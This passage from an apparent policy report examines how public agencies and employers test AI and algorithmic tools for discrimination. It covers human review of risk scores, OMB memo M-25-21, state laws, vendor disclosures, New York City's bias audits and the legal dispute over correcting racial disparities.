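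Reviewers can also ignore a tool. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, and they seldom changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and did not account for its present circumstances. Where caseworkers treat scores this way, correcting bias in the model may change few decisions.

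Reviewers can discriminate more directly by overriding recommendations more often for one group than another. In a 2019 study of bail in Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants with moderate risk scores than for similar white defendants. Testing the model alone would not detect this, because the recommendation was the same for both groups.

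An agency's override rate is therefore poor evidence that review works. The frequent overrides in Allegheny could reflect careful correction or prejudice. Better evidence comes from comparing staff who have the tool with staff who do not, and from measuring harm with information from outside the agency.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports such a trial in a county child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. For a random selection of reported families, teams of about five workers could consult a tool's score from 1 to 20 before deciding whether to investigate. They used it in at least 73% of those decisions. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children in the group with access to the tool, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. The teams did not simply investigate families with high scores. Their notes suggest that the tool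 let them spend less effort reading case histories and pay more attention to recent changes in a family.

With the tool, workers investigated low-scoring Black children less often than without it, at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but the reductions were not statistically significant by the usual standard, and only 4% of the children were Black. The law and practical constraints ruled out letting the software decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what it would have done. They concluded that workers with the tool did better than the software would have alone, partly because the workers avoided investigating Hispanic and low-income children excessively.

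This is the best evidence that human review can help, but it concerns teams that discussed each case and understood what information the score used. It is weak evidence about a lone examiner with hundreds of flags to clear. An agency could test such an examiner more cheaply by adding closed cases with deliberately wrong scores to the queue and checking whether the examiner catches the errors equally often for each group. It could also apply the matched-pair test to reviewers by giving different examiners the same file and score with only the name changed.

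### What to log

Some of the evidence missing from these studies would have been easy to keep. With the records below, an auditor could separate the software's contribution to a disparity from the reviewers'.

| Record | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|
| Every case considered, including those the software left out | Whether the search or threshold excluded a group |
| Model version, threshold and inputs on that date | Whether an update changed the disparity |
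| The score or text the reviewer actually saw | Whether a display fault affected the decision |
| Search terms and filters | Whether staff selected by age or sex |
| Reviewer's identity, decision and reason for any override | Whether some reviewers override selectively |
| Later results, including appeals and reversals | Whether equal decisions led to equal outcomes |
| Results for a random sample of unflagged cases | How many people in each group the software missed |

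Each person also needs one stable identification number. Allegheny's original data had errors in children's identification numbers, one of several faults that led to the revised figures.

Written reasons have limited value, because reviewers may give a respectable reason for a decision they made on other grounds. Auditors can learn more if reviewers record a provisional decision before seeing the score. They can then compare it with the final decision to see how often the score changed the reviewer's mind, and in whose cases. This takes extra time and may make reviewers cling to their first opinion, so an agency could require it only for a random sample of cases.

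## What agencies must test and what vendors disclose

Federal agencies get their instructions on testing AI mainly from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The current instructions are in OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. It requires agencies to test their most consequential tools before using them, but it dropped an earlier requirement to compare how well a tool works for different demographic groups. It creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an untested tool cannot sue under it.

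### When federal AI counts as high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on civil rights, privacy, health, and access to jobs, housing, credit, education and government services.

M-25-21 lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include face recognition in law enforcement, crime forecasting, fraud detection in government services, decisions about benefits, medical diagnosis, immigration risk assessments and screening of applicants for federal jobs. An official can decide that a tool in one of these categories is not high-impact, but must explain the decision in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The agency must normally publish a summary.

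Human oversight does not by itself exempt a tool. But a tool that only contributes to a decision might not be a principal basis for it, and the memorandum includes no test for telling the two apart. A federal agency that used a score like Allegheny County's could argue that the screener's own assessment of the call was the principal basis for the decision.

M-25-21's definition of AI also excludes software that follows only rules written by people. Michigan's fraud software, MiDAS, worked that way, so a federal copy might not need testing under the memorandum. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from its testing requirements.

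### The seven minimum practices

For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven practices:

1. It tests the tool before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If it cannot see the vendor's code or data, it can query the system and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test cases and obtain the results. A matched-pair test needs no more access than this.
2. It completes an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on civil rights, with plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
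3. It monitors the tool in use for adverse impacts, including possible violations of civil rights law.
4. It trains the staff who operate the tool to interpret its output.
5. It provides suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. It offers people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. It gives users and the public a way to comment on the tool, where appropriate.

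The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular tool if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them.

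Agencies had 365 days to comply. After 3 April 2026, they had to stop using any high-impact tool that did not meet the requirements.

### What survived from 2024

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, the Biden administration's March 2024 OMB memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The table compares M-25-21 with M-24-10's requirements for tools affecting people's rights.

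| Subject | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment and testing before use | Required | Required |
| Comparing performance across demographic groups | Required | Not among the minimum practices |
| Checking whether inputs act as proxies | Required | Not among the minimum practices |
| Monitoring | For discrimination against protected groups specifically | For adverse impacts, including possible civil rights violations |
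| Stopping use | If the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination | If proper risk mitigation is not possible |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required | Not among the minimum practices |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Required where practicable, with exceptions such as fraud detection | For pilots only, when possible |
| Consulting the public | Required, including affected communities | A way to submit feedback, where appropriate |

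An agency could now satisfy the testing requirement with one accuracy figure for everyone, because none of the seven practices requires it to compare groups. A careful agency would still compare them, since it would otherwise struggle to monitor for civil rights violations.

The 2024 requirement concerned disparities in a model's performance, such as its accuracy and precision. A test for those disparities could have missed the bias in the hospital algorithm that predicted spending instead of illness.

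GAO notes that federal law also requires OMB's guidance to identify best practices for addressing discriminatory impact on legally protected groups. One of M-25-21's stated aims is to mitigate unlawful discrimination, but its minimum practices include no method for measuring discriminatory impact.

### How agencies complied in 2026

Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some required information about risk management. Agencies had filed most of those entries before the deadline, so the figure reflects how much work remained rather than final compliance.

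FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when the deadline passed. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the risk management fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others out of deployment. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact tool had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not published updates.

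Waivers were rare. The Energy Department had one for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which didn't need it because the department had classed the tool as not high-impact. Agencies could avoid the requirements more easily by deciding that a tool was not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two of its tools in April, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system.

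FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies placed 110 uses in a new category for tools presumed to be high-impact but found not to be. Many said the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, argued that this is hard to judge when software informs a person's decision, and that it would be much easier to ask whether the tool is part of the decision-making process at all. Brookings matched tools across years and found that, of those previously classed as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement tools. Most of the matched tools therefore remained subject to the rules, but some of those that lost the label can affect people's liberty.

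The Department of Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months late. In January FedScoop had noted that ICE agents were already using the face recognition app Mobile Fortify although the agency had not finished its impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had since filled in most of its risk management entries, but other changes raised new questions:

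- Customs and Border Protection decided that an identity tool for travellers was not high-impact. It gave no reason and deleted the risk management information it had already published.
- ICE reclassified a licence plate tool as a pilot, which exempts it from the minimum practices, and deleted its safeguard entries. The tool had been in operation since September 2025.
- ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025. The previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

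ICE also retired a résumé-screening tool it had introduced only in January and its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated non-citizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the minimal transparency standards set by the Trump administration.

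Smaller agencies also have gaps in their reporting. The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses of AI, but GAO found that it had not consistently disclosed its AI uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*. Even a complete entry for an AI use gives little information about discrimination, because an agency can report that it tested a tool without publishing error rates for any group.

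### A narrower reading for federal hiring

In August 2026 the federal personnel office, OPM, encouraged agencies to use more AI in hiring. It advised them that software for evaluating applicants is generally not high-impact, even though pre-employment screening is presumed high-impact under M-25-21. OPM reasoned, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), that the justification for a decision comes from an official's review if the official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the software's work.

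This argument is weakest for the applicants whom software ranks low. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 2,000 applicants and a manager studies those 50 carefully. The manager has independently justified the choice among the 50, but the software was the only reason the other 1,950 went no further. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job without being subject to the minimum practices. Title VII applies to federal hiring however the agency classifies the tool.

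### Political neutrality in purchased language models

Executive Order 14319 of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, separately requires the language models that agencies buy to follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer should not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts answers, and cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when asked for pictures of them.

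OMB put the order into practice in December 2025 with another memorandum, M-26-04. Agencies must write the two principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. At a minimum, they must obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They can ask for more, including bias evaluation results, but the memorandum doesn't require a particular test or passing score. It applies to purchased language models whether or not their use is high-impact.

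Political slant and discrimination are different faults, and an evaluator looks for them in different ways.

| Question | What the evaluator does | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model accurate? | Asks questions with known answers | Errors, or confidence where the evidence is uncertain |
| Does it have a political slant? | Makes the same request from opposing political positions | A full answer for one side and a refusal or a feeble answer for the other |
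| Does it discriminate? | Changes a signal of a protected characteristic in an otherwise identical case | A different decision, score or description |

For the second test, an evaluator might ask a model to write a persuasive essay for stricter immigration limits and another for looser ones, then compare their quality. Anthropic published such a test in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Language models graded the answers, so their political biases could have affected the scores.

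A model can pass a test for political bias and fail one for discrimination, or the reverse. It might write equally good essays for both sides of the immigration debate but mark down benefit claims written in African American English, or it might treat every claimant alike but refuse to argue for one party's policies. The two subjects overlap when a model favours applicants of one race or sex, because the order is also meant to prevent such discrimination. In several studies, models preferred Black or female job candidates. An agency that found this in its own hiring model would have a contract problem and possibly a Title VII one.

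The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, launched USAi in August 2025, a service that lets agency staff try models from several companies before buying them. FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025) reports that GSA checks each model for unsafe content such as hate speech, tests its answers to questions and tries to break its safeguards. The service also shows which models have the highest and lowest bias scores. These scores can help an agency draw up a shortlist, but the agency would still have to test the model on its own cases, because bias in language models varies greatly with the task and the instructions.

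GSA also proposed a standard AI contract clause for vendors in March 2026. It then left the clause out of that round of contract changes and extended the comment period after companies asked for more time, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

### Virginia's procedure, step by step

Virginia's guidebook for state agencies is far more specific about discrimination than M-25-21. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics calls it a reference document but states that bias testing is mandatory for AI systems that affect individuals. An agency chooses the groups to compare and a definition of fairness suited to the decision, calculates selection and error rates for each group, checks whether the differences could be due to chance, and examines combined groups. It repeats the tests after each retraining of the model, and at least once a year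 for high-risk systems.

The agency also sets limits in advance. The guidebook's example requires an impact ratio of at least 0.85 and allows gaps of up to five percentage points in false positive and false negative rates. If a tool has a disparate impact, the agency must ask whether a legitimate need justifies it and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, legal questions that federal policy does not include in the testing procedure. Without a justification, the agency cannot deploy the tool until it fixes the problem.

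Some of the guidebook's own examples show how easily an agency could go wrong. One example has 100 people in each of two groups and reports approval rates of 45% and 30%, for an impact ratio of 0.67. But its error counts imply approval rates of 47% in group A (42 correct and 5 mistaken approvals) and 45% in group B (30 correct and 15 mistaken), for a ratio of 0.96. An agency that checked only that ratio would approve the tool, even though it would wrongly reject 40% of the qualified people in group B, compared with 16% in group A.

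In a second example, a fraud tool has a false positive rate of 1% for group A and 4% for group B. The guidebook rightly calls the fourfold difference a problem. But the gap is only three percentage points, so it meets the five-point limit and doesn't trigger even the guidebook's suggested warning, which starts above three points. Where false accusations are rare, an agency needs to limit the ratio between the groups' error rates as well as the gap.

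In a third example, 44% of the people rated high-risk in group A reoffended, as did 46% of those rated high-risk in group B. The guidebook concludes that the tool overpredicts risk for group B, because it gives more of that group the high rating. The figures do not support this, since the rating was about equally reliable for both groups and the example implies that 27% of group B reoffended overall, compared with 19% of group A. As with COMPAS, different base rates can explain why a tool rates more of one group as high-risk.

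The guidebook is stronger on monitoring and purchasing. For high-risk systems, it recommends daily automated checks and a monthly formal assessment. It tells agencies to ask vendors which protected characteristics they tested, how many people were in each group and what biases they know about. Agencies should then repeat the tests with data on Virginians. Contracts should give the agency the right to run its own tests and to end the contract if the vendor cannot correct a bias. Agencies must tell the public about a system's known biases, but publishing the figures for each group is optional.

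### Two state laws

Connecticut put comparable duties into statute in 2023. A state agency may not introduce an AI system until it has assessed whether the system would cause unlawful discrimination or an unlawful disparate impact, and may not introduce the system if the agency's head decides that it would. The act also requires a public inventory and continuing assessments of systems already in use. It lets state officials choose the measures, so an assessment could be rigorous or superficial.

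A Texas act that came into force in January 2026 takes a different approach. Government agencies must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and they may not use AI to give people social scores. The act bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. An evaluation showing a large racial gap would therefore count for much more in Connecticut than under the Texas act.

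### What vendors tell public buyers

These procedures depend on information that vendors often hold. OMB recommends that federal agencies document the limitations of the AI tools they buy and the origin of the tools' data, and keep testing the tools in real-world conditions. Many state and local governments start with the AI FactSheet, a questionnaire from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies. Its 23 open-ended questions for vendors cover matters such as a product's purpose, training data, performance and governance.

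In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied 39 completed FactSheets for products sold to local governments. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers from one (little or no relevant information) to three (substantive disclosure).

Vendors were best at describing their products' intended uses and limits, for which 16 of the 39 received the top score. They disclosed much less of what a buyer would need to assess bias. On training data, 22 received the lowest score. One described its data only as "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet". Another ten named the type of data but rarely said where it came from or which people it covered, so a city could not tell whether the records resembled its own residents.

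Of the 39 vendors, 21 reported no performance results. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. Other vendors gave a number without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, so buyers could not compare products. If a vendor does not explain how it calculated its overall accuracy, a buyer cannot work out the error rates for women or older people.

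One vendor wrote that it managed algorithmic bias through mandatory human review. This answer is not evidence that the product treats groups equally. A buyer could follow up by asking who reviews the outputs, what they see and how often they overrule the software.

The interviews suggest why the answers contained so little detail. The coalition publishes many completed FactSheets in a searchable registry. Vendors saw them partly as advertising and feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public records requests. Some could not answer because they had built their product on another company's language model and knew little about its training data. Among buyers, one official worried about the risks of AI for women and people of colour, while another did not want technical detail and cared only about whether a product solved the problem.

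The sample is small and covers vendors willing to complete a voluntary form that many expected the public to read. Vendors may disclose more in private, once a buyer has agreed to protect the information. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating the FactSheet as an introduction and relying on independent audits, trials and the buyer's own tests to judge quality. They also suggest studying whether vendors disclose more when a law, such as New York City's rules on hiring software, specifies exactly what to measure.

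### What a bias audit proves in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have had it audited within the past year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law does not require an audit by age or disability and sets no minimum ratio. An employer can therefore publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although it might face a claim under Title VII.

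The audits can also miss large disparities when an employer's cutoff differs from the median score. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The published audit would correctly report an impact ratio of 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and these are 140 men and 60 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

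Combining data from several employers can also hide disparities, and the city's rules often allow it. For example, two employers might each use the tool on 100 men and 100 women. The first selects 60 men and 30 women, and the second selects 30 men and 60 women. Together they select 90 men and 90 women, a ratio of 1, although the ratio at each employer is 0.5. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which can exclude Native American applicants, for instance. None of the required figures measures whether the score predicts good work.

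Few employers have published audits. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators had checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, since some may not use such software. Others may have decided that the law does not cover them, because it applies only to tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Under the city's definition, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. As with the federal "principal basis" test, the organisation using the software initially decides whether it must be tested, and an employer with poor results has a reason to decide that it does not.

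The city has done little to check those decisions. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department relied heavily on complaints and had received only two in two years, but rejected candidates rarely know what software an employer used. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, staff sent three quarters of them to the wrong place.

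A public employer considering an audited tool can still get some use from the audit if it asks the vendor for the figures behind the ratios: the number of people in each group, the results for each employer and the selection rates at the threshold it plans to use. It would then need to run the tool on its own past applicants and check separately whether high scorers did the job well.

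## Whether correcting a disparity is itself discrimination

Lawyers for the Trump administration argue that changing an agency's software to reduce a racial disparity can itself be racial discrimination, and that the law may not pressure anyone into making such a change. Defenders of disparate impact law reply that an institution can adopt a fairer rule without treating anyone differently because of race. The Supreme Court has not settled the dispute, and an institution's legal risk depends mostly on what it changes and when.

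### The argument

The Office of Legal Counsel made the argument in its June 2026 opinion on Title VII, drawing on Justice Antonin Scalia's concurring opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). It has three premises:

1. Changing a system because of its racial results is a decision based on race, even if the new system looks neutral.
2. Liability for disparities pushes institutions to make such changes.
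3. The government may not push them to do so, because it may not discriminate by race itself.

If all three are true, disparate impact liability violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection unless courts confine it tightly.

*Ricci* began in 2003, when New Haven, Connecticut, gave exams to firefighters seeking promotion. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.54. No Black candidate scored high enough for any of the vacant posts. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit and discarded the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in their favor. It held that the city could discard the results only if it had strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. The city lacked such evidence because the exams were job related and nobody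 had shown that an equally valid alternative was available.

The ruling interpreted Title VII and did not address the Constitution. Scalia joined it, but wrote that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate impact law was compatible with equal protection. In his view, the law places "a racial thumb on the scales" because it requires employers to look at the racial outcomes of their policies and act on them.

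Building on this, the Office of Legal Counsel reasons that an employer who makes a change in order to alter the racial balance intentionally discriminates against whichever group's share falls. It adds that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some protected group, so employers always have a reason to fear a lawsuit. It also argues that if Congress cannot order employers to discriminate by race, it cannot get the same result by threatening them with liability.

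The Office's three corrections to Title VII are meant to limit disparate impact claims to one role, which is to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. Scalia had suggested that the claims might survive in that role.

### Is a fairer design a decision based on race?

New Haven told its candidates which exam would decide their promotions, and they studied for it for months. The city then threw out the results after seeing the race of the people who had done well. The *Ricci* majority distinguished this from designing a test, saying that Title VII lets an employer consider beforehand how to give people of every race a fair opportunity. A city that compares two hiring models before using either is much closer to designing a test than to discarding its results.

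Scalia himself made a similar distinction in a 1989 case about public contracts in Richmond, Virginia. He wrote that a city could help firms that discrimination had shut out by giving preference to small or new businesses. Such a programme might benefit one race more than another, but he did not consider it to be based on race. The Office's focus on purpose is hard to reconcile with this view, since a city might adopt the preference precisely to change who wins its contracts.

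A more recent case concerned a selective public high school in Fairfax County, Virginia. The school board dropped the entrance exam and reserved places for strong students from every middle school, partly because it wanted a more diverse student body. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to review it the next year. The Office of Legal Counsel supports its position by citing Justice Alito's dissent from that decision, which Justice Thomas joined. The dissent is not law, but it shows that at least two justices are sympathetic to that position.

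### Does liability push institutions towards racial balancing?

An employer can answer a disparate impact claim by showing that its practice is job related, which involves no racial balancing. Title VII also states that it does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that proving job-relatedness is so expensive that employers prefer to adjust their numbers. It supports this claim with court opinions and legal scholarship but does not estimate how often employers do this. New Haven did adjust its numbers and lost in court, so the law already penalises an employer that overreacts. The Office answers that the city's fear of being sued still shows what the law encourages.

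In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Dallas nonprofit argued that Texas had approved too much subsidised housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too little in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but warned that liability based on statistics alone could lead to racial quotas. To prevent this, it required claimants to show that a specific policy caused the disparity, gave defendants room to explain their policies, and told judges to prefer race-neutral remedies. A trial judge later applied these limits and ruled against the nonprofit because it had not proved causation.

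Both sides rely on this decision. The Office of Legal Counsel reads the limits strictly and treats disparate impact liability within them as the most the Constitution allows. Defenders of disparate impact law note that the Court upheld disparate impact claims with the limits in place. The Court also said that a housing authority's awareness of race does not by itself invalidate a race-neutral attempt to reduce segregation. That statement is hard to reconcile with the view that any change prompted by results that differ by race is discrimination.

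Hardly anyone disputes that the government may not force others to discriminate by race, but people disagree about whether disparate impact law does so. If an institution can comply by justifying its practice or replacing it with another neutral one, the law does not require a racial preference.

### The Supreme Court's decisions of 2026

*Louisiana v. Callais*, the voting rights case, supports the Office of Legal Counsel's position. The Office quotes the Court as applying strict scrutiny "if race played a role in a decision made by a government actor". Read broadly, those words could cover an official who picks a model after looking at its racial results. The Court also objected to a federal statute that, as lower courts had applied it, forced states to discriminate by race.

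However, Louisiana had sorted voters by race to create a majority-Black district, while an official who chooses between two neutral models does not sort anyone by race.

On 2 June the Court issued a short unsigned opinion in *Allen v. Milligan*, a dispute over Alabama's electoral districts. The Office quotes it as referring to the "tension" between disparate impact claims under Title VII and "our colorblind Constitution", but the Office added the words "disparate-impact" and "Title VII" in brackets. The passage suggests that the Court might be receptive to the argument, but the Court did not rule on employment or software.

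*Callais* may also change what claimants have to prove. People who challenge an electoral map must now offer an alternative map that serves all of the state's legitimate aims "just as well". The Office wants the same rule for job applicants, who would then need to produce a better model and would usually need the employer's data to build it.

### Five responses to a disparity

The table lists five actions an institution might take, from safest to riskiest. The second column applies the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning, including to actions its opinion does not discuss.

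| Response | Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning | Defenders of disparate impact law | Legal risk, if the groups are racial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring results by group | Useful evidence of intent, but the law should not pressure employers to do it | Necessary | Low |
| Fixing a faulty target variable | Acceptable if the aim is a better prediction | Acceptable | Low |
| Choosing the least disparate of equally accurate models | Points both ways | Acceptable, and sometimes required | Moderate |
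| Setting different thresholds by group | Discrimination | Nearly always discrimination | Very high |
| Fixing each group's share | Discrimination | Discrimination, except as a rare court remedy | Very high |

Measuring results by race does not change anyone's result. A federal court in Texas upheld the census questions on race in 2000, distinguishing collecting data from treating people unequally. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as evidence, but objects that the Uniform Guidelines lead employers to study racial effects and so bring race into nearly every employment practice. By contrast, Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that a new Connecticut act lets courts count proactive bias testing in an employer's favour.

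A hospital that replaces predicted spending with predicted illness as its model's target does so to find its sickest patients, a reason that would hold even if they were all of one race. A racial disparity may have alerted it to the mistake. Since a 1977 Supreme Court decision, a government accused of acting for a racial purpose can defend itself by showing that it would have made the same decision without that purpose. An agency that corrects a target variable should therefore record what the old one measured wrongly as well as the disparity it caused.

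The Office's opinion conflicts with itself on the choice between equally accurate models. If every neutral act aimed at racial balance is discrimination, so is choosing a model because it produces less racial disparity. But the Office also reasons that an employer who refuses an equally effective alternative with no downside probably wanted the disparity. It would make little sense for the law to treat both refusing and accepting the alternative as signs of discrimination. The opinion is more coherent if it allows an institution to reduce a disparity only when doing so sacrifices no accuracy or money. Defenders of disparate impact law would often accept a small loss of either.

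They draw their own line at the next step, where an institution treats two people with the same score differently because of race. Congress banned this in hiring in 1991 by making it illegal to use different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A software score probably counts as such a test. Outside hiring, separate racial thresholds would face strict scrutiny.

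Courts have been more willing to let the government take sex into account. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the FBI could require 30 push-ups of male trainees and 14 of female trainees if the two standards demanded the same level of fitness. The same year, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores that took sex into account, because including sex made the scores more accurate. The defendant had based his challenge on due process, so the court did not decide whether using sex in the scores satisfied equal protection.

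Setting each group's share in advance is a quota. The Supreme Court has rejected racial quotas in university admissions since 1978, and in *Inclusive Communities* it limited disparate-impact claims to prevent such quotas. The main exception is a court order to remedy proven discrimination. In 1987 the Court upheld an order requiring Alabama's state police to promote one Black trooper for each white one, after the force had resisted earlier orders for years.

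### Why equally accurate models can differ

An accuracy figure shows how many mistakes a model makes, but not whom they harm. Many models can therefore be equally accurate and still select different people, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

Suppose a city scores applicants on their years of experience, *x*₁, and a short call-handling test, *x*₂, both converted to a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each measure has a correlation of 0.5 with later job performance. They have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, because experienced people tend to do well on the test. If *w* is the weight on experience, the score is *wx*₁ + (1 − *w*)*x*₂, and its correlation with performance is:

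0.5/√[1 − 0.2*w*(1 − *w*)]

Swapping *w* and 1 − *w* does not change the result, so a model that puts 80% of the weight on experience predicts performance exactly as well as one that puts 80% on the test.

Suppose 500 white and 500 Black people apply. White applicants average 0.6 standard deviations higher on experience but only 0.2 higher on the test. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve and the city selects the top half of all applicants, the results are roughly as follows.

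| | 80% experience, 20% test | 20% experience, 80% test | Test only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with job performance | 0.508 | 0.508 | 0.500 |
| White applicants selected | 304 | 279 | 270 |
| Black applicants selected | 196 | 221 | 230 |
| Impact ratio | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Moving most of the weight to the test reduces the disparity without reducing accuracy. Dropping experience reduces the disparity further but makes the predictions very slightly worse. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's standard, the city could probably refuse the test-only model because its effectiveness is debatable. A court that followed the older approach might find the difference in accuracy too small to matter.

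The first two models give different results for nearly 90 of the 1,000 applicants, so more than 40 people would lose a place if the city switched. Supporters of the switch argue that it burdens no identified person. Before the city scores anyone, nobody knows who would lose a place, and no applicant has a right to the model that favours experience. Once the city has announced its results, those people can be identified, and the case resembles New Haven's. An institution should therefore finish its search for a model before it scores real applicants.

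### How to search for a less discriminatory model

A city could run the search in five steps:

1. It defines the purpose of the tool and the minimum acceptable accuracy before looking at any group's results.
2. It trains many candidate models with different inputs, weights, target variables or samples of the training data. None of them receives race as an input.
3. It measures each candidate's accuracy and impact ratio on records that it did not use for training.
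4. It rejects the candidates that are not accurate enough and chooses the least disparate of the rest.
5. It checks the chosen model on a third set of records that played no part in the choice.

Some developers reduce disparities during training by having the software minimise its prediction errors plus a penalty for the gap between groups. The finished model does not need an applicant's race as an input, but racial data have shaped its weights. The larger the penalty, the more accuracy is lost to close the gap, and the more the result resembles a fixed share for each group.

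A search can also produce a disguised racial preference. If the software may use any input, it could add points for living in a mostly Black ZIP code, which would work much like a lower threshold for Black applicants. The argument that a neutral rule can hide a racial decision is strongest in a case like this. The city can guard against this by allowing only inputs that predict job performance among people of the same race.

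The improvement may also vanish on new data. For example, the city might test 50 candidate models that all have a true gap of 5 percentage points between the groups' selection rates. With 10,000 applicants in the test records, each estimate of the gap would typically be wrong by about one point. If these errors were independent, the smallest of the 50 estimates would average about 2.8 points, and the city would think it had nearly halved a gap that had not changed. The false improvement is smaller in practice, because similar models tend to be wrong in the same direction. Testing the chosen model on new records shows whether the improvement is real.

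Records can mislead if they are old or incomplete. Amsterdam adjusted its welfare model to reduce bias on past applications, but the bias reversed when the city used the model on new ones. An employer knows the job performance only of people it hired, so two models that look equally accurate may differ in how well they judge the people it rejected.

### Colorado's 2024 law and the xAI lawsuit

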